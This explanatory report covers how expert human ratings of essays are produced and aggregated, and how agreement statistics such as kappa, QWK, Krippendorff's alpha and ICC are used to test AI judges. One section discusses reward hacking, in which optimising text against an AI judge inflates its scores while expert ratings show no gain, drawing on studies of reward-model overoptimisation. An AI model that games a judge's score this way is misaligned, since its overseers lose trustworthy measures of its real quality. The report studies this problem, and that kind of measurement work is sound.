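# Expert Human Ratings as the Reference for Essay Quality: How Reliable They Are and How They Are Used to Test AI Judges

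## Why essay quality is measured by expert judgment

An expert rating of an essay is a score given under a stated procedure by someone with relevant training or a relevant profession, such as an examiner or a writing teacher. Universities and civil services have used such scores to choose among candidates since the nineteenth century. More recently, researchers have treated them as the correct answers when testing AI judges, which are language models that score or compare texts in place of human readers. Researchers also use expert scores to check whether a system optimized for high marks from an AI judge is producing better essays or only getting higher marks.

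Essay quality is measured by expert judgment because no firmer standard is available. A teacher can compare a pupil's answer to a sum with the right one, and a programmer can run code against a set of tests. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls such tasks verifiable, because a definitive ground truth settles whether the output is correct. In non-verifiable tasks the criteria are subjective, so the score has to come from human feedback, a model trained on human preferences, or another language model. Essay grading is mostly non-verifiable. Software can count spelling mistakes and check quotations, but two essays with no mistakes may still differ greatly in quality, and these checks can't measure that difference.

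The lack of an answer key makes it harder to train models to write. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) observes that this method works where an exact checker exists, and that elsewhere practitioners use learned scores, which are fragile and tend to pick up irrelevant features such as length. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes the same difficulty in story writing, where researchers have turned to AI judges.

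Estimates of essay quality cannot be checked against an external measurement, as estimates of weight can. In *Problems in Probabilities* (1890), the economist Edgeworth asked 96 people to guess his weight. About half of the guesses fell within five pounds of the centre, and the average was 10 stone 11 pounds, his actual weight. He also asked eighty people how many five-pound notes weigh as much as one gold sovereign. The true figure was about six, but half of them answered 50 or more, and one answered 20,000. The wide scatter of these answers was some warning of error, but it did not show the direction. When Edgeworth split the answers into two batches of forty, the midpoints were 55 and 30, both much too high. Only weighing could show that people were right on average about the man and badly wrong about the banknotes.

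Wells, in *A Statistical Study of Literary Merit* (1907), gave an early argument for asking experts rather than just a large number of readers. He had twenty people, most of them graduate students of English at Columbia University, rank ten American authors, and he argued for choosing the best-informed judges because their rankings vary least. He also held that merit which impresses nobody is not merit in any legitimate sense. On that view, informed opinion is what literary merit consists of, not just evidence of it. The argument from low variation is weaker than it seems, because people who had the same teachers will also agree with one another. Wells saw part of this problem. The rankings of the poet William Cullen Bryant fell into two clusters, possibly according to the region the judges came from, and he warned that the method was "as much a measure of the judges as of the judged".

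A more modest case for experts is that trained readers can apply written criteria, and other trained readers can repeat the exercise. Untrained readers have known weaknesses. For example, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that crowdworkers flag fewer errors in text with an assertive tone. The same guidelines hold that neither human nor machine judgment provides an objective ground truth, and expertise does not change that.

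### Quality, oracle and proxy

A test of an AI judge on essays involves the essay's quality, however one defines it, the expert ratings, and the AI judge's score. The expert ratings are the *oracle*, the source of scores that the experiment treats as correct. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in this sense for the human scores in an essay-editing experiment. The AI judge's score is the *proxy*, a cheaper measure that researchers use in place of the oracle. The oracle estimates quality, and the proxy estimates the oracle, so when someone reports that a judge is "90% accurate", the figure measures how well the judge's scores agree with the expert ratings, not how well they reflect the essay's quality.

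Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed a section from a published paper, had a language model write a replacement, and asked AI judges which version was better. The judges picked the model's text in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When the judges used a rubric (written criteria that say what each score means) generated by a language model, the model's text came out ahead every time. Li and colleagues count this as a failure of the judges, and they may well be right, since they chose high-quality papers. But their test uses authorship as the reference for quality, so their conclusion assumes that the expert's section is better. A reader who doubts that assumption for a particular paper can hold that the judge was right.

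If three expert raters score an essay 5, 7 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 10, and an AI judge gives it a 9, it is unclear whether the judge's score is wrong.

The judge's score is 2.33 points above the experts' average of 6.67. But if a gap that large counted as an error, one of the experts would be wrong too. The rater who gave 5 is 2.5 points below the other two, who gave 7 and 8 and average 7.5.

Perhaps "wrong" means that the judge missed the average score a very large panel would give. Three ratings are weak evidence of that. Their standard deviation is 1.53, so their mean has a standard error of 0.88. Without other information about the raters, the conventional 95% interval for the large panel's average runs from about 2.9 to past the top of the scale, which includes the judge's 9. If earlier work on many essays had established that single raters typically stray by 1.5 points, the interval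 would shrink to roughly 5.0 to 8.4 and exclude it. Whether these scores show that the judge was wrong therefore depends on what is already known about the raters.

The AI judge might also use the scale differently from experts. If it scores every essay about two points higher than they do, it may still rank them all correctly, but it will pass too many at a fixed pass mark.

Finally, "wrong" could mean that the essay does not deserve a 9. The ratings are evidence of this only to the extent that we trust the raters. If all three missed a subtle argument that the judge's score reflected, the score would be correct but would still count against the judge in any test that used their ratings as the reference.

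### True score and error

The standard formula for part of this in test theory is observed score = true score + error, or *X* = *T* + *E*. The *true score* is the average an essay would get over endlessly many ratings by comparable raters. The idea comes from Edgeworth, who defined the "true mark" as "the mean of the marks given by an indefinite number of equally competent examiners" and treated each actual mark as an observation of it with some error. The three raters' errors for the essay above are −2, 0 and +1 if its true score is 7, or −1, +1 and +2 if it is 6. Nobody observes *T* directly, but the errors average out to zero over the population of raters, so a larger panel's average comes closer to it. Nine raters with the same spread would reduce the standard error from 0.88 to about 0.5.

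Edgeworth also analyzed real marks. Two examiners had each marked the same 400 English compositions, and their marks for a composition typically differed by 67 (the root mean square), against an average mark of 227. One examiner was consistently more generous than the other, by about 20 marks. A rater's tendency to score lower than others on the same essays is now called *severity*. After Edgeworth removed this constant difference, a typical discrepancy of 64 marks remained, or 28% of the average mark. Nearly all of the disagreement was therefore about particular compositions rather than a difference in severity.

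In this equation, any bias that all comparable raters share becomes part of the true score *T*, not the error *E*. If every examiner in the population gives an extra point for length, a long essay's true score is one point higher, and adding examiners will never remove that point. The true score is therefore the average score that a certain population of readers would give, rather than a measure of the essay's worth.

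*Reliability* is the extent to which other raters would give the same scores. Formally, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between essays rather than from the raters, and several agreement statistics estimate it or something close to it. *Validity* is the extent to which the scores measure quality. A panel that scored essays by counting their words would be perfectly reliable, but it would be measuring length. Validity still requires reliability, because scores that consist mostly of random error cannot track quality very closely.

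AI judges can also give stable verdicts but miss changes that should alter them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges with edits that left the property being measured intact and minimal edits that changed it. A good judge should keep its verdict after the first kind of edit and change it after the second. Judges with high stability scored 0.945 on keeping the verdict but only 0.319 on changing it when they should. In the same paper, a simple model that used only surface form reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons. A judge could therefore agree with many of those votes for poor reasons, though this doesn't prove that the voters judged by surface form, since better answers may also look different.

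*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives good reason to think that a judge's own consistency can't replace a comparison with experts. Zhu had a language model check short science answers against ten-item checklists, and constructed the answers so that the correct verdicts were known. The judge erred on 4.72% of items, almost always by crediting something the answer lacked, yet a common internal-consistency coefficient was nearly the same for its verdicts (0.5223) as for the error-free ones (0.5231). The coefficient mainly reflected the set of answers. Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge needs either correct labels or a design that varies the scorer, for instance by rewording its instructions. Essays can't be given error-free labels as the science answers were, so the only labels available are expert ratings, which contain errors of their own.

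Evidence on validity is harder to find than evidence on reliability. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several kinds, including whether scores cover all relevant aspects of the property being measured, correlate with other measures of it, and predict related outcomes. For example, an admissions office could compare essay ratings with later grades in writing courses, though those grades are also expert ratings. According to the software-engineering guidelines, researchers often have to argue for validity on conceptual grounds. This is one reason published studies tend to report agreement between raters and leave readers to judge validity.

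### Reward hacking, and two uses of the oracle

*Reward hacking* occurs when optimisation raises the proxy's score but the oracle does not confirm the improvement. Optimisation here means any process that produces or selects texts for a high score, such as training a model on the judge's scores, repeatedly rewriting an essay in response to them, or generating several drafts and keeping the one that scores highest.

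Formal definitions of reward hacking differ in how broad they are. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two ways of behaving that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house whose owner values three rooms equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. By this standard almost every proxy is hackable, including any AI judge that ever ranks two essays differently from the experts. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require that the proxy correlate with the true reward on ordinary behaviour, and they call it hacking only when optimisation drives the true reward below its starting point. Suppose a judge's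 mean score rises from 6 to 9 while the experts' mean stays at 6. This report counts that as reward hacking because the experts' scores don't confirm the rise, but under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition the experts' mean would have to drop below 6.

Researchers use expert ratings to test AI judges in two ways. In a fixed-set check, experts rate a collection of essays once, the AI judge scores the same essays, and researchers can compare the two sets of scores at any time. In a check under optimisation, the essays keep changing in response to the judge's scores, and researchers test whether the experts' scores rise along with the judge's.

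Checking an AI judge against expert ratings is harder when a model is being optimised against that judge, partly because of cost. Each stage of optimisation produces new essays, which need new ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found human labels too expensive for this purpose and used a large "gold" model in place of human raters. As they optimised against smaller proxy models, the gold score first rose and then fell.

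Selecting the essays that a judge scores highest also tends to select those it has overrated. In the simplest case that Gao and colleagues consider, the judge's score (the proxy) equals the gold score plus independent random noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, an essay that the judge scores two points above average has an expected gold score only one point above average. Such noise exaggerates improvement, but the gold score still rises with the proxy on average. For the gold score to fall, something else has to go wrong, for example if a correlation that holds for ordinary texts breaks down for the unusual ones that optimisation finds, which are rare in a fixed set of ordinary essays.

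A judge that looks adequate on a fixed set can fail in even a single round of selection. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with reference labels across 5,000 prompts. When he used it to pick the best of four responses to each prompt, it achieved only 21% of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, and the correlation among responses to the same prompt was only 0.27. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share to 61%, so part of the problem was how Landesberg had elicited the scores. An essay judge could fail in the same way, by separating strong writers from weak ones but barely detecting differences between drafts of the same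 essay. Optimisation relies on the judge detecting those differences, and only expert ratings of the later drafts can show whether they improved.

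## How an expert rating of an essay is produced

An expert rating depends on who the raters are, what instructions they follow, which essays each of them reads, and how researchers combine the scores. Each of these choices can reduce one kind of error and introduce another. Adding raters averages out the new error only if that error varies from rater to rater.

### Recruiting, instructing and assigning raters

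*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of creativity in fiction, recruited 26 professional writers through the mailing lists of leading American creative-writing programmes and through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each writer first annotated at least one practice passage, and the researchers corrected any misunderstanding of the instructions. The writers earned about $100 for ten passages, which took two to three hours. Screening like this lowers random error by keeping out people who can't or won't do the task, but it also narrows the range of readers, since writers from similar programmes may have similar tastes.

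The rater then scores the essay against a rubric. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that does this and suggests revisions. The paper took four criteria (content, organization, vocabulary and language use) from an established rubric for learners of English. The rater picks a level for each criterion, and a weighted sum gives a total out of 100. In one example, the weights are 25, 20, 30 and 25 and there are five levels, so an essay at levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 gets (25×3 + 20×2 + 30×3 + 25×3)/5 = 56.

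A rubric reduces disagreement about what to reward, but it can also leave things out or define a criterion too broadly. Bai and colleagues dropped a fifth criterion, mechanics, because the original rubric gave it only 5% of the weight. One person who wrote a rubric for their system found that "organization" was also capturing grammar, and wanted to narrow the wording. Bai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which evaluators added, split and revised their criteria as they read more texts. An evaluator may therefore judge the fiftieth essay by a different standard from the fifth, even with the same rubric.

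Raters then practise on sample essays and compare their scores with agreed ones. Exam boards call this standardisation, and its purpose is to make marking as reliable as possible (Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues, 2019, *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes*). Standardisation can bring strict and lenient raters closer together, but it can also spread a mistake. If the lead examiner overvalues long introductions, a good training session will teach the other raters to overvalue them too, so the scores will agree more but be worse.

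Hiding a text's source keeps raters' expectations about it from influencing their scores. Bai and colleagues' raters did not know what kind of feedback a writer had received. Handwriting is harder to hide without changing the text. Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool* attributes the biggest errors in a set of English school trials to human bias, particularly about handwriting. Typed copies would remove the handwriting bias, but No More Marking, the company that ran those trials, concedes in *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) that its AI transcription sometimes improves a child's writing by imposing sense that the original lacked. Raters may also infer an essay's source from its style, whatever the researchers do.

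How essays are assigned to raters matters because raters differ in severity. If one rater scores all the first drafts and another scores all the revisions, a difference in severity looks like a change in quality. Random assignment turns that difference into random error. Giving several raters the same essays allows researchers to estimate the difference and subtract it, but fewer essays get rated, since 120 ratings can cover 120 essays once or 40 essays three times. Saakyan and colleagues put five human passages and five machine-written ones in each batch and gave the batch to three writers, so each writer applied the same standard to both sources.

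Raters can tire while scoring, and their overall impression of an essay can influence scores that are meant to be separate, an error known as *halo*. Working alone keeps raters from copying one another, but then nobody points out their misreadings.

### Combining the scores

The mean uses all the information in the scores, while the median is less affected by a single careless score. With a large panel, the choice hardly matters. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) analysed 150 essays from an English exam for 16-year-olds in England, each marked by the same 17 examiners. The mean of the 17 marks correlated with the pupils' English Literature results at 0.740, and the median at 0.732.

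Another method is adjudication, in which a senior rater settles the cases where two raters differ by more than a set amount. Benton and Gallacher did not test it, but they had marks from the exam's principal examiner, which correlated with the Literature results at 0.692, compared with 0.620 for the average of two randomly chosen examiners. Seniority seems to help, though less than a large panel does. Adjudication also doesn't correct the rating when both raters misjudge an essay in the same direction, because they don't disagree about it.

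A majority vote suits yes-or-no judgments, but it can discard most of the cases a study is meant to find. In Saakyan and colleagues' study, writers marked individual expressions as creative or not. Among the expressions with the most unusual wording, about 9% of the individual judgments were "creative", and about 21% of the expressions got that label from at least one writer. With just under three judgments per expression, these figures imply that most of the expressions marked creative got only one such vote, so a majority rule would discard them. Some of those votes were probably mistakes and others may have come from the most perceptive reader, but it is impossible to tell which from the vote count alone.

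### Scores, choices and edits

A single overall score is quick to give and lets the rater weigh qualities that no rubric lists. Separate scores for each criterion show why an essay did badly, but they take more work and leave more room for the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality influences the scores for others. Both methods require a numerical scale, which raters use in different ways.

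Experts can also edit the text. Saakyan and colleagues describe reward models (models trained to predict human preferences) that learned from machine-written passages paired with expert-edited versions, with every edited version treated as better than its original. Passages that one of these models scored highly were more likely to contain expressions that the study's writers had independently judged creative. An edit shows exactly where a text fails. But treating every edit as an improvement means that an editor's habits count as improvements too, and it doesn't show how the edited passage compares with a different essay.

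The remaining option is to ask raters which of two essays is better. This removes the effect of a rater's severity, since a strict rater and a lenient one can both prefer essay A to essay B. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023) tested this method with crowd workers and short answers. The workers were right 73% of the time when they sorted answers into categories and 86% when they compared answers. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, rose from 0.66 to 0.80. The two tasks had different answer formats, which may explain part of the gain. Short answers with a known solution are also much easier to judge than essays.

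### From choices to a scale

Choices alone do not give scores. The usual way to get them is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assigns each essay *i* a strength λᵢ and assumes that the log-odds of preferring *i* to *j* equal the difference in strength:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = λᵢ − λⱼ

Suppose raters prefer essay A to B in three comparisons out of four, and B to C in three out of four. The odds are 3 to 1 each time, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. If we set B's strength at 0, A's is 1.10 and C's is −1.10, in units called logits. The model then predicts that raters would prefer A to C nine times out of ten, although nobody has compared them. This greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed, but it assumes that a single scale can measure quality. If readers like A for its argument and C for its prose, the prediction may be badly wrong.

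With more essays, software searches for the strengths at which each essay's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A hundred essays form 4,950 possible pairs, but *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) reports that No More Marking normally asks a school for only 1,000 comparisons, so each essay appears in 20. With so few, some essays win or lose every time, and the best-fitting strength for such an essay is infinite. Analysts avoid this with a small correction, and a common one counts 14 wins out of 14 as 13.7.

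### How reliable comparative judgment is in schools

Schools and exam boards call this method *comparative judgment*. An early study, *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012), reported a reliability of 0.97 when 23 teachers and examiners judged 564 geography essays. It used an adaptive version, in which software uses earlier results to pair essays of similar strength, because comparing the best essay with the worst adds very little information.

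The objection is that adaptive pairing inflates the reliability figure. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that it could produce values above 0.8 from random data. To see why, suppose all the essays are equally good and every choice is a coin toss. The winners of the first round meet other winners in the second. An essay that wins four tosses in a row has beaten opponents with winning records, so the model gives it more credit than it would for four wins over random opponents. Repeated losers sink in the same way. The scale stretches at both ends, and the usual reliability formula counts the stretch as real difference between essays:

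reliability = 1 − (average error variance / variance of the estimated strengths)

The 150 exam essays provide a test on real judgments, because Bramley and Vitello had one group of examiners judge them in adaptive pairs and another in random pairs. The reported reliability was 0.97 for the adaptive pairs and 0.72 for the random ones. According to Hamilton and Tawn, the estimated strengths had a standard deviation of 4.65 logits under adaptive pairing, 1.77 under random pairing and 1.52 when all the comparisons were combined. The random-pair figures imply an error variance of about 0.87. With the same error variance and a standard deviation of 4.65, the formula gives a reliability of 0.96. The wider spread alone is therefore enough to explain nearly all of the apparent advantage of adaptive pairing.

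Benton and Gallacher compared all these scores with the pupils' English coursework marks and English Literature results. They also turned the 17 examiners' ordinary marks into artificial comparisons by treating the essay an examiner had marked higher in each pair as that examiner's choice.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Estimated examiner minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with Literature |
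|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for each examiner's use of the scale | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Mean of two marks | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Mean of two adjusted marks | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Adaptive pairs | 14.4 | 25 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Random pairs | 13.4 | 23 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Artificial pairs made from marks | 13.4 | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Mean of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

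Despite their high reported reliability, adaptive pairs predicted no better than random ones. The artificial pairs did about as well as the real ones, so Benton and Gallacher conclude that putting two essays side by side does not improve an examiner's judgment. They attribute the benefit of comparison to collecting many judgments per essay and to statistics that remove differences in severity between examiners, both of which ordinary marking can also use. Comparison took about as long as marking each essay three times but predicted only about as well as marking it twice.

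Their argument seems right to me about these essays, though some of the numbers are soft.

The outside measures covered only 121 to 128 pupils, so gaps of 0.05 could be due to chance, and examiners reported the marking times from memory. However, only the examiners who compared essays had marked this paper before, which should have favoured comparison.

Statistical corrections can reduce some of the distortion caused by adaptive pairing. Hamilton and Tawn tried one that in effect gives every essay a small fraction of an extra win and an extra loss against every other essay. It cut the spread under adaptive pairing from 4.65 to 1.91, or to 1.43 at a stronger setting, but the stronger setting shrank the spread under random pairing too much. The right setting therefore depends on how adaptive the pairing was. According to *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry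 Model* (2026), no one has yet proved that a Bayesian version of the model converges on the correct strengths when earlier outcomes determine the pairs.

### Trials with AI judges

No More Marking now uses language models to make many of the comparisons. In *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, the company says that it first asked a model to mark each piece separately, but that the model made baffling errors and its marks often differed from the human consensus. Having the model choose between two pieces worked much better. By February 2026, the company had used the system on nearly half a million pieces of writing by pupils aged 5 to 16.

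No More Marking checks the AI system by building a scale from the AI's choices, asking teachers to judge some pairs, and counting how often the teacher prefers the piece with the higher AI score. It claims 82% to 83% agreement for 2025–2026, but that figure means little without knowing how close in quality the paired pieces were. If essays have a spread of 1.5 logits, roughly that of the 150 exam essays, and are paired at random, a judge that always picked the stronger essay would agree with a single examiner's choice only about 79% of the time. With a wider range of pupils, that maximum would be higher, and 82% would be less impressive.

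A fairer comparison is how often teachers agree in the same trials. Research Schools Network reports 85% to 90% for teachers and 80% to 85% for the AI, yet describes the AI as more consistent. In a history trial, the AI agreed with the human decisions 77% of the time. These figures come from the seller of the system or from an article promoting it, so an independent trial that published the pairs would provide much stronger evidence.

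*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) suggests why comparison helps AI judges. Judges that rated academic papers directly inflated the grades by 1.98 to 2.78 points, against 0.04 to 0.67 for methods based on comparison. But direct ratings separated good papers from bad about as well as one of the comparative methods did (0.682 against 0.672, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They failed at a fixed pass mark because nearly every paper passed. Between those two methods, comparison mainly corrected how the judges used the scale, as it did for the examiners.

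### Two tutors and 96 essays

To check their AI judge, Bai and colleagues had two English tutors score a sample of revised essays. Forty-eight participants had produced 192 texts by revising four short, medium-quality essays with different kinds of AI feedback or none. The researchers drew 96 of these at random, balanced across the two essay topics and three feedback conditions. The tutors came from a university language centre and had five and eight years' experience of scoring essays. After a short online orientation, they worked independently, at their own pace, within one day. Both scored the same 24 essays, and they divided the other 72 equally, so each scored 60.

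On the 24 shared essays, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.96 for the total score, with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 0.98. For the separate criteria, alpha ranged from 0.80 (content) to 0.87 (language use), but the intervals were wide. The interval for content was 0.55 to 0.95. The tutors agreed about content more than they would by chance, but the interval is too wide to tell whether their true agreement reached 0.80, the level that Bai and colleagues cite as reliable.

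An overlap of 24 essays is better suited to checking whether one tutor marks more harshly than the other. If the tutors' totals for the same essay typically differed by about five points in either direction, their average difference over 24 essays would have a standard error of about one point, so a consistent gap of three points would probably show up. But the overlap can't show how a third tutor would have scored. And since all the texts were revisions of the same four essays, it is weak evidence of how well even these two tutors would agree on other topics or kinds of writing.

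Bai and colleagues then compared the AI judge's scores with the tutors'. The quadratic weighted kappa, an agreement statistic that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements most, was 0.88 for the total score and between 0.53 and 0.73 for the separate criteria. They describe the reference as the average of the two tutors' scores, but 72 of the 96 essays had only one tutor's score. On a separate set of 640 learner essays with existing expert scores, the same judge reached only 0.68 for the total. The larger set better indicates how the judge would do on new essays because it contains hundreds of different texts.

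### Who counts as an expert

Whitehouse and Pollitt found evidence that judges need to be teaching at the level they are judging, so even an experienced university lecturer may be a poor judge of a 16-year-old's geography essay.

Saakyan and colleagues offer evidence that experts and the general public want different things from a text. They asked GPT-5, a language model from 2025, to find novel expressions in a passage and "non-pragmatic" ones, meaning those that did not fit their context. They then tested whether the number of each predicted which of two passages people preferred. The experts were three writers who compared trained writers' imitations of famous authors with language models' imitations. The crowd preferences came from LMArena, a public website where visitors compare the outputs of two models. Each group's preferences covered 450 comparisons.

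Both the experts and the crowd tended to prefer passages with more novelty, though the relation was only marginal in the crowd. The crowd also tended to reject passages in which GPT-5 had found more non-pragmatic expressions (coefficient −0.26, *p* = 0.020), but there was no detectable relation for the experts (−0.05, *p* = 0.832). Saakyan and colleagues suggest that crowds and experts may differ over which expressions are faulty. If so, an AI judge could match the public's idea of awkward writing but not the experts', and a test against crowd ratings would not reveal the problem.

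The evidence for this is weaker than the difference in *p*-values suggests. The experts' result implies a standard error of about 0.24, so their true coefficient could easily be −0.26 as well. The two groups also read different kinds of text. GPT-5 was poor at finding the expressions that the writers had marked as non-pragmatic, scoring about 13.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, against 2.3 for random guesses. A count that inaccurate might not predict expert preferences even if experts cared a lot about context.

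### Raters who use AI tools

An expert rating is independent of an AI judge only if the expert actually produced it. A rater who works alone and online can paste an essay into a language model and copy the score. Bai and colleagues, for example, relied on the tutors not to do this. Requiring written reasons, as Saakyan and colleagues did for novel and creative expressions, is only a partial safeguard, because a model can write those too.

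Even a modest amount of copying from AI models would distort a test of an AI judge. Suppose experts' own scores correlate at 0.60 with the judge's, and a fifth of the ratings are copied from a model that scores exactly as the judge does. If the two sets of scores have the same average and spread, the measured correlation rises to 0.68. Copying would also hide reward hacking. If optimisation raises the judge's mean from 6 to 9 while the experts' real mean stays at 6, the same share of copied ratings would raise the reported expert mean to 6.6, making a worthless change look like a small improvement.

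Excluding everyone who uses AI tools could remove the raters most familiar with AI text. Saakyan and colleagues cite a study which found that people who use AI for writing are better at recognising it. Supervised scoring sessions would prevent copying without excluding AI users, but they cost more and would rule out some of the busiest experts.

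## How agreement between raters is calculated

Two raters can rank a set of essays identically and still never give the same essay the same score. Suppose rater A gives ten essays 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 on a six-point scale, and rater B, who is stricter, gives each essay one point less. Their agreement is perfect, fairly good or worse than chance, depending on the statistic used, so a reported figure means little unless the reader knows which statistic produced it.

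### Matching scores

*Exact agreement* is the share of essays to which both raters give the same score. *Adjacent agreement* is the share on which their scores differ by at most one point, although some researchers use the term only for differences of exactly one point. For A and B, exact agreement is 0% and adjacent agreement is 100%. Neither figure shows that the same rater gives the higher score every time.

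Both figures also include agreement that happens by chance. A rater who gave every essay a 4 without reading it would match A exactly on 40% of the essays and come within a point on 80%. According to *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021), giving every essay the most common score can produce an accuracy of 60% or more. Adjacent agreement is especially easy to reach on a short scale. Two people picking scores at random would come within a point of each other 62.5% of the time on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 44% on a scale from 1 to 6.

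*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the exact agreement, and pₑ is the exact agreement expected if each rater kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. A gives a 4 to 40% of the essays and B gives a 4 to 20%, so by chance both would give a 4 to 8% of them. The same calculation gives 2% for a score of 2, 8% for a 3 and 2% for a 5. These add up to pₑ = 0.20, so κ = (0 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = −0.25. The rater who always gives a 4 gets a kappa of exactly 0. Kappa is weak for essays because it ignores the size of a disagreement. It treats a one-point difference between A's and B's scores the same as a four-point difference.

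### Correlation and quadratic weighted kappa

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

A's average is 4 and B's is 3, and each essay's score is as far above or below the average for A as it is for B. The top and bottom of the fraction both equal 12, so r = 1. Correlation is not affected by how severe the raters are or how widely each one spreads the scores. If B's scores were half of A's, the correlation would still be 1. This is harmless if only the ranking matters, but with the original scores and a pass mark of 4, A would pass seven of the ten essays and B would pass three.

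*Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) takes account of severity and of the size of each disagreement. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) calls it the standard measure in automated essay scoring. The usual definition, as *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) gives it, is:

QWK = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that got an *i* from the first rater and a *j* from the second, and Eᵢⱼ is the number that luck would produce. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, show that nobody needs to fill in these tables, because the top of the fraction is just a sum of squared differences. The bottom also simplifies, which gives:

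QWK = 1 − (mean squared difference) / (s²ₐ + s²ᵦ + (ā − b̄)²)

Each variance s² is the sum of squared deviations from the rater's average, divided by the number of essays. A's and B's scores each have a variance of 1.2, their averages differ by 1, and the squared difference between their scores is 1 on every essay. So QWK = 1 − 1/(1.2 + 1.2 + 1) = 1 − 1/3.4 = 0.71. If the two raters had the same average and spread, QWK would equal the correlation. Any difference in average or spread moves QWK closer to zero.

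Because QWK squares each difference, one three-point miss counts as much as nine one-point misses. Suppose two new raters, C and D, score the same essays as A. Rater C has the same average as A but differs by one point on six essays, three times upward and three times downward, giving 2, 4, 2, 5, 3, 4, 4, 6, 4 and 6. Rater D matches A on nine essays but gives the best one a 3 instead of a 6. Exact agreement with A is 40% for C and 90% for D, and Cohen's kappa is 0.21 for C and 0.86 for D. QWK ranks them in the opposite order, at 0.80 for C and 0.57 for D. Which rater is worse depends on how much harm one large error does, but QWK fixes the weight of that error in advance. *Beyond Holistic Scores* objects that the fixed quadratic penalty may not match what the rubric's levels mean.

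Squaring the differences also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, and so does using correlation. Vaughn and Justice give the example of a five-point scale on which the difference between a 1 and a 2 may not equal the difference between a 4 and a 5.

Another result from Vaughn and Justice implies that tuning a scorer for QWK can make its errors larger. The predictions with the smallest squared error cluster around the average score. Moving them away from the average until their spread equals that of the human scores gives the highest QWK. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.70 with the human scores, this stretching raises QWK from 0.66 to 0.70 but also raises the average squared error from 51% to 60% of the human scores' variance.

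### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Kappa and correlation each compare two raters at a time. *Krippendorff's alpha* handles any number of raters, and they need not all have scored every essay:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared difference between scores for the same essay, and Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the pool, whichever essays they belong to. For A and B, Dₒ = 1. Their twenty pooled scores give Dₑ = 3.05, so α = 1 − 1/3.05 = 0.67. QWK estimates chance agreement from each rater's own mix of scores, whereas alpha pools all the scores and treats the raters as interchangeable. Alpha therefore counts B's strictness as disagreement but doesn't show that B was the stricter rater. Researchers can also replace the squared difference with another measure, such as whether the scores match, so two alphas are comparable only if they use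 the same measure.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) starts by dividing the variance of the scores into a part due to differences between essays, a part due to differences in the raters' severity, and a residual for everything else. It has two main forms:

ICC for absolute agreement = σ²essay / (σ²essay + σ²rater + σ²residual)

ICC for consistency = σ²essay / (σ²essay + σ²residual)

For A and B, the variance estimates are 1.33 for essays, 0.50 for raters and 0 for the residual. The ICC is 0.73 for absolute agreement and 1.00 for consistency, so an ICC reported without its form could be either number. Both forms pool the raters, so one careless rater in a good panel can go unnoticed. With only two raters, the estimate of rater variance is also very imprecise because it is based on a single difference in severity.

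### The same raters on a narrower set of essays

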